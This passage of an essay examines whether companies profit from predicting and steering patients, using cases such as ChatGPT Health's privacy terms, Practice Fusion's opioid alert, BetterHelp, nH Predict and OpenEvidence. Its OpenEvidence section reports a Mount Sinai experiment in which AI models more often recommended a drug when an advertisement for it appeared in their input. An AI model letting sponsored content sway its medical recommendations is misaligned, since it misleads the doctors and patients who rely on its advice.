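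OpenAI largely gave up the separate space in July, when it opened the service to American adults. It had found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access happened elsewhere in ChatGPT. Users can now link hospital records and Apple Health, which collects data from watches and fitness apps, and ChatGPT can draw on them in any conversation. It might remember a food allergy when suggesting a restaurant, for example. The service is included in both free and paid plans at no extra charge.

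OpenAI's promises about this data have changed within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Training | Advertising | Permission to use linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | No training on linked records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings | No targeting based on either | ChatGPT asks each time by default |
| September | No change announced | No change announced | New connections follow the user's general setting, which by default allows "low-risk actions" |
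| November | No training on linked records, but conversations that refer to them may be used, depending on settings | No targeting based on linked records | Users can still choose which accounts to connect |

The July promises come from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the September change from its help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and the November rules from its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on the 19th.

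The November change matters because an answer about a record often repeats what is in it. If the runner asks about a heart test, ChatGPT may quote the result, the date and the drug the doctor prescribed. OpenAI promises not to train on the linked record, but it may train on the conversation that quotes it. The setting that allows this training is on by default (The AI Downside, *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default*, 2026), so a runner who never changes it may be contributing medical details. OpenAI says it wants to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", and real conversations probably help with that.

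The July promise also covered advertising based on conversations about the records, whereas the November notice mentions only the linked data. OpenAI's general policy of keeping advertisements away from health conversations still offers some protection. If the runner disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the linked records within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already quoted from them remains until the runner deletes the conversation.

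HIPAA doesn't cover ChatGPT Health. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, helps patients move their records into apps of their choice. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* points out that when patients do this, the copied data lose HIPAA's protection. The hospital's own copy remains protected.

OpenAI sells other versions to hospitals and doctors that do support HIPAA compliance. In September it announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). The same heart test could therefore reach OpenAI twice under different rules. If the hospital connects it, OpenAI is a contractor, and HIPAA and the contract limit what it may do. The limits come mainly from OpenAI's own promises, consumer protection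 law and state laws such as Washington's if the runner connects it.

The Federal Trade Commission's breach rule probably applies as well, since it covers electronic health records that draw on several sources and are managed by the people they describe. It would require OpenAI to report an unauthorised disclosure. The commission also warned in 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly loosens its privacy policy for data it already holds. A company has much more freedom to change its terms for future conversations if it announces the change openly.

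## Whether companies profit from predicting and steering patients

A company that holds patients' records doesn't always gain by influencing the patients. A drug company that licenses anonymous tumour records, for example, mostly wants to learn about tumours. Zuboff applies her theory to health care but gives no test for separating such cases from those where companies have the incentives she describes. The four conditions below are an interpretation of her theory.

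1. A company keeps or reuses data beyond what the patient's care requires. A hospital needs a trace of the runner's heartbeat to treat it. If somebody later uses the trace to sell something, it has become behavioural surplus.
2. The data yields predictions about identifiable people. A model of how heart disease develops doesn't count, but an estimate that this runner will soon need a blood thinner does.
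3. Someone other than the patient pays for the result.
4. The company can intervene in what patients or their doctors do.

A company that meets all four conditions can make money by steering a patient for somebody else's benefit. Meeting them doesn't prove that the company does so, or that anyone is harmed.

The third condition is less informative in medicine than in online advertising, because insurers and governments pay for most medical care in rich countries, including the care that patients want. The important question is whether the payer gains from something the patient would not choose.

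| Business | Data beyond care | Prediction about an identifiable person | Someone else pays | Can influence patients or doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion: an opioid maker's prescribing alert | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes, doctors |
| GoodRx and BetterHelp: advertising that uses health data | Yes | Yes, by Facebook | Yes | Yes, patients |
| Flo: period-tracking data sent to Meta | Yes | Not shown | Yes, Meta's advertisers | Not shown |
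| nH Predict: forecasts of how long care should last | Yes | Yes | Yes, insurers | In dispute |
| Vitality: life insurance priced partly on exercise | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, customers |
| OpenEvidence: an AI assistant that lives on drug advertising | Yes | Yes, but about doctors | Yes, drug companies | Probably doctors, to an unknown extent |

### An opioid maker's prescribing alert

For years, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave medical practices free software for keeping patients' records and earned its money from other companies. In January 2020 it admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would get doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The opioid maker's marketing department paid the money and helped design the alert. That November,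 Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that covered these payments.

Emma Court of Bloomberg reported in 2020 that the alert prompted doctors on screen for information about a patient's pain, then displayed a menu of treatments ranging from a referral to a specialist to an opioid prescription. It appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. Practice Fusion had forecast that the alert would bring the drug company almost 3,000 extra patients and up to $11.3 million in sales.

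On that forecast, each extra patient would cost the drug company about $350 and bring in up to about $4,000. Only about one alert in 80,000 would have to produce a new patient. An effect that small would be very profitable but nearly impossible to notice in any one doctor's prescribing.

According to court documents, doctors who received the alerts prescribed these opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But doctors who treat more people in pain would probably have seen more alerts anyway. Trials of unsponsored alerts give better evidence that alerts can change what doctors do. Janice Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled more than 100 of these trials in the *BMJ* and found that the alerts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

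Practice Fusion clearly met three of the conditions but barely met the one about prediction, because its alert followed fixed criteria rather than an estimate of what any patient would do. A company that controls a doctor's screen at the right moment can evidently steer treatment with a simple rule, without the elaborate forecasts Zuboff emphasises.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in all. More than $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture, under an agreement that let the company avoid trial if it reformed. Commins (2020) reported that this was the first criminal case against a seller of electronic health records. The rest of the money settled civil claims, including claims that the company took kickbacks for thirteen other alerts. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the claims about the other alerts remain allegations.

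### Health companies that bought advertising

GoodRx, which uploaded customers' drug purchases to Facebook, collects fees from the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers when people use its coupons. It therefore gains if an advertisement reminds someone with heart disease to fill another prescription, though the patient may gain too. The company's 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission bars it from sharing health data for advertising.

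BetterHelp, which sells therapy online, comes closer to Zuboff's theory. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company had promised to keep people's health information private and then used it for advertising. According to the complaint, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over 4 million of them to its users. BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had already been in therapy, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. The commission said this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers.

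Those other people had told BetterHelp nothing. Facebook's software picked them out because it estimated that they resembled therapy patients. That estimate is a prediction product in the full sense, and BetterHelp paid for the chance to act on it. The case meets all four conditions, but that doesn't settle whether the result was bad, because some of the people who saw the advertisements presumably needed therapy and benefited from it.

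BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission began refunding about 800,000 customers, an average of less than $10 each.

The evidence about Flo, the period-tracking app, gives weaker support to the claim that companies profit from predicting and steering patients. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Flo had broken its privacy promises, and settled the case in 2021 without a fine. The 2025 jury verdict against Meta established that data left the app, but not that Meta predicted anything from it or that an advertiser used it to influence a user. Meta says that it doesn't want such data and that its terms forbid app makers from sending it.

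Murdoch worries that companies will neglect privacy if they can profit from patients' data and the penalties are smaller than the gain. GoodRx's $1.5 million penalty equalled about 17 hours of its 2022 revenue. BetterHelp took in about $1 billion that year, and its payment equalled roughly three days' revenue.

### Forecasts of how long a patient needs care

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought for roughly $2.5 billion, developed a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Potter, a former executive at the insurer Cigna, now criticises the industry. Insurers have used nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American government's health insurance for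 older people. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount for each member, so an insurer usually saves money when a nursing home stay ends sooner.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement.

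UnitedHealth replies that the program doesn't make coverage decisions. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but allowed the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The company's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the families win, they will show that UnitedHealth broke that promise, but the ruling won't establish that insurers are wrong to use forecasts.

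The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose, expected savings and staff incentives. But UnitedHealth can withhold the program's data, rules and source code, so even a trial may not reveal how accurate the forecasts were.

In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the families can represent other patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September, it let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The record up to that order contains no ruling on whether UnitedHealth did what the families allege.

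The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% appealed. News stories often misreport this as a 90% error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. An insurer might not worry about errors when so few patients appeal, since it would have to pay in only 18 of these cases.

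Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals are therefore far more common across the industry than the complaint alleges for nH Predict, though still rare.

A US Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the families' account, but insurers had relaxed many approval rules early in the pandemic, so 2020 was an unusually lenient year to compare against.

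Internal naviHealth documents obtained by the news site STAT set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the company's program had forecast, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If an insurer stops paying on the forecast day and the patient goes home, the forecast looks accurate whether or not the patient was ready. This is the clearest medical example of a company making its own prediction come true, though its motive would be to save money, since nobody was paying for accuracy.

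Lokken's family says the forecast harmed him by determining what his insurer would pay for, which didn't require any change in his behaviour. Similar lawsuits against Humana and Cigna are under way. Humana used the same program, and Cigna's critics say a different system let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second.

### Insurance priced on exercise

In 2018 the American life insurer John Hancock added its Vitality programme to all its new life policies. Customers can share data from a watch or phone and earn discounts and rewards for exercising. The insurer keeps this data to set prices. The rewards are meant to change customers' behaviour, which Zuboff would call conditioning.

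However, the life insurer's interests are unusually close to its customers', because it pays out when they die and so makes more money if they live longer. By contrast, the seller of predictions in the stress-app example scored better when people became ill. A company that sells pensions for life would save money if its customers died early, even if it used the same watch and data.

In 2018, the research institute RAND Europe studied more than 400,000 Vitality members for the company. Members who took an Apple Watch, which they had to pay for if they didn't exercise enough, were active on about 34% more days, or 4.8 extra days a month. But they chose this deal, and people who plan to exercise more have the best reason to accept it.

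Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif (2019) offered a workplace wellness programme to a random selection of nearly 5,000 employees at the University of Illinois and found no significant effect on medical spending or most health behaviour. But the employees who took part already had lower medical costs and healthier habits the year before it began, so simply comparing them with everyone else would have made the programme look successful.

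Discounts also affect people who can't change their behaviour. A customer with damaged knees may earn fewer points and pay more, although the programme hasn't influenced how far that person walks.

### Drug advertising in doctors' AI assistants

OpenEvidence is an American company whose AI assistant answers doctors' questions from medical journals. About two thirds of American doctors use it, and investors value the company at $15 billion (Stenlund, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, 2026). The assistant is free for doctors. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News that drug companies pay for advertisements, which appear during the few seconds it takes to produce an answer and then disappear (*Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?*, 2026).

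Sacra's *OpenEvidence*, a profile for investors, estimates that the company's annual revenue rate reached $300 million in July 2026. It had about 703,000 monthly active users by June, so it earned roughly $430 a year per user. That is about 250 times what ChatGPT earned from advertising per user just before the 2026 holidays. A doctor is much more valuable to a drug company than a member of the public because one doctor can determine which drugs hundreds of patients take, and insurers usually pay for them.

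OpenEvidence's privacy policy lets it record which topics doctors engage with and use this to tailor advertisements to their specialty and interests. Nadler also says the company learns from doctors' questions how they reason. The predictions concern doctors more than patients, since OpenEvidence told doctors in a 2025 website notice to leave out anything that could identify a patient. But a question about the runner's heartbeat can show that a doctor is about to choose a drug for someone.

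A French-language summary for doctors, *OpenEvidence* (2026), describes a study of 271 million such questions, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. A third were about treatment, and only 14% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% fell outside the doctor's own field, where errors are harder to spot. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

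OpenEvidence says that its advertising and answer systems are "fully unconnected" and that advertisers can't influence answers. An experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York suggests that AI models' answers can change when they are shown advertisements. The researchers gave 12 models 33 medical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

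Many of these changes were between medically acceptable treatments. The runner might need a blood thinner, for example, and several could be reasonable. A reader would see nothing wrong with the answer, and only 29.9% of a sample of written answers mentioned the advertisement. The advertisements did not clearly lead the models to recommend unsuitable drugs.

The experiment doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers are biased, because the researchers put the advertisement in the text that the model read. If OpenEvidence keeps its two systems apart, only the doctor sees the advertisement.

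Drug marketing seems to affect what doctors prescribe. The economist Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted visits from drug companies' sales staff. The market share of the drugs those staff promoted fell by 1.67 percentage points, from about 19%, relative to prescribing by similar doctors elsewhere. A sales visit is more persuasive than a few seconds of advertising, but OpenEvidence's advertisements reach doctors while they are thinking about treatment. No published trial has measured how these advertisements affect prescribing.

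The company may come to depend less on advertising. In May 2026 its chief executive said it was working on a version for organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence*. If hospitals paid for the assistant, the company would have less reason to please drug companies, though it might have more reason to help hospitals cut costs.

### How much prompts and rewards change patients' behaviour

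Researchers have tested digital prompts on patients in very large trials. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2022) sent text messages about flu vaccination to a random selection of the almost 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers in their trial. Over three months, 29.4% of those who received no message got vaccinated at Walmart. The messages raised this rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective message told people that a flu shot was waiting for them.

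If each text costs a cent, Walmart can send 100 for a dollar and get two more vaccinations. The company sells the vaccine, so it has a commercial reason to send the texts, and it finds the customers in its own pharmacy records. Yet most doctors would be pleased with the result, and Walmart is open about the purpose of the messages.

Prompts have less effect when most people already do what the prompt suggests. Niklas Dyrby Johansen and colleagues (2023) tested electronic letters encouraging flu vaccination on more than 960,000 Danes aged 65 or over, about 80% of whom would get the vaccine without a letter. The most effective letter, which mentioned possible benefits for the heart, raised that share by 0.89 percentage points. Most of the others had no clear effect.

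Rewards can have larger effects, at least while they last. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) asked 281 office workers to walk 7,000 steps a day. A group with no reward reached the goal on 30% of days. A group that started each month with $42 and lost $1.40 for every missed day reached it on 45%. A third group could earn the same total by being paid $1.40 for each successful day. It reached the goal on 35% of days, and its difference from the unpaid group could be due to chance. Three months after the payments ended, no rewarded group did measurably better than the unpaid one.

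Getting patients to take medicine every day is harder than getting them to have a single vaccination. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2017) gave about 1,000 people who had survived a heart attack electronic pill bottles, entry into a daily cash lottery and the option of having a friend check on them. After a year, they were no better at taking their medicine than 500 patients who received ordinary care, and just as likely to return to hospital with heart or artery problems.

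A company that wants to change a patient's treatment has good reason to approach the doctor rather than the patient. Prompts to patients typically change what one or two in a hundred do, and often fewer. The alerts to doctors in Kwan's analysis changed treatment by nearly six percentage points on average, and each doctor can prescribe for many patients.

### Whether medicine is different

Much of medicine consists of changing behaviour, which Zuboff objects to when companies do it. A doctor who persuades the runner to drink less has done a good job. Muller and colleagues point out that "surveillance" in public health often just means collecting data systematically to improve health, without the sinister meaning it has elsewhere. If we used the four conditions to treat every reminder or health record as suspicious, we would condemn much useful care.

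Doctors also have duties that advertisers don't, and the law sometimes enforces them severely. A shoe company may pay for a well-timed "buy" button, but an opioid maker committed a crime when it paid for an alert in a doctor's software, because American law forbids kickbacks for anything that federal health programmes pay for. The law therefore already bans, in medicine, one of the practices that Zuboff wants to abolish everywhere.

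Many companies that buy medical data, such as AstraZeneca, don't want to influence the people it describes. The licensing business meets the conditions about surplus and outside payment but not the one about identifiable people.

The case for extending Zuboff's theory starts with the companies that these duties don't bind. The doctors who used Practice Fusion's software owed their patients honest advice, but they didn't know who had designed the alert. Their duty made the scheme more valuable, because patients who might have distrusted an opioid maker's advertisement had good reason to trust their own doctor, and the doctor trusted the software. BetterHelp's therapists also had professional duties, but its marketing staff were uploading email addresses.

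Patients are also in a weaker position than most consumers. Someone who dislikes a running app can delete it, but a patient can't choose the hospital's record software and usually doesn't know its name. Medicare Advantage members can normally change plans only at certain times of year. In most states, those who go back to the government's own insurance after falling ill may find that no company will sell them the extra cover most people want with it. An insurer can therefore disappoint its sickest members with little risk of losing them.

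People can sometimes resist together. In early 2018 West Virginia planned to charge public employees $25 a month more for their health insurance unless they joined a fitness-tracking programme, and teachers' anger made the state back down. Patients in nursing homes would find it much harder to organise.

Zuboff's theory fits some health companies well and others badly, depending mainly on who pays them. It fits best where a company earns money from a drug maker or an advertiser while patients or doctors believe they are getting neutral advice. An insurer that ends payment too early, by contrast, profits from a prediction without needing to steer anyone.

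### Influence over health itself

Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University, thinks that attention to privacy can distract people from the greater danger of technology companies gaining influence over health itself. In *Blind-sided by Privacy?* (2021) she discusses the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built during the pandemic. It was good for privacy because the records of whom people had met stayed on their phones. The four conditions also gave hardly any reason to object to it, since nobody bought predictions or sold advertising.

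But the two companies had decided how every health authority's app would work on almost all the world's smartphones. Britain wanted to collect the data centrally so its scientists could study how the disease spread. Its app worked badly on iPhones without the companies' system, and the government abandoned it in June 2020. France kept its central design, and few people used the app at first.

Sharon draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that success in one area of life shouldn't give people power in another. Apple and Google earned their position by making good phones and software. They have no special knowledge of public health, and voters can't remove them.

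Zuboff sees the same episode as the last stage of surveillance capitalism. Sharon's explanation doesn't depend on the companies extracting data, so it fits this case better. It also means that a ban on surveillance advertising wouldn't solve the problem. But many privacy experts preferred the companies' design to the governments', so the companies may have used their power well here.

Murdoch similarly argues that hospitals and health services may become dependent on technology companies as AI expertise concentrates in those companies. OpenEvidence could raise Sharon's worry even if it stopped selling advertising. When most of a country's doctors consult one private assistant, the company that runs it influences which studies they read and which treatments they consider.

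### Patients' trust

Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt (2025) surveyed about 2,000 US adults and found that 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. They also found that 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

In *Post-COVID Public Health Surveillance and Privacy Expectations in the United States*, Seberger and Patil (2021) asked 19 Americans about an imaginary thermometer app that tracks a contagious disease and keeps running after the outbreak ends. The participants routinely expected its maker to pass their data to unknown companies for profit, but many still justified using it by appealing to "the greater good". The sample is very small and the app is hypothetical, but the study suggests that people may expect commercial exploitation even from an app that serves public health. Seberger and Patil fear that such expectations could spread to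 doctors and hospitals.

Distrust can also change what patients do. In 2021 the National Health Service in England planned to collect family doctors' records in a central database for research and planning. Campaigners warned that companies might get access, and more than a million people opted out in one month. The government postponed the plan. Many of them probably had nothing against medical research, but they could only keep their records from a company they distrusted by withholding them from most researchers as well.
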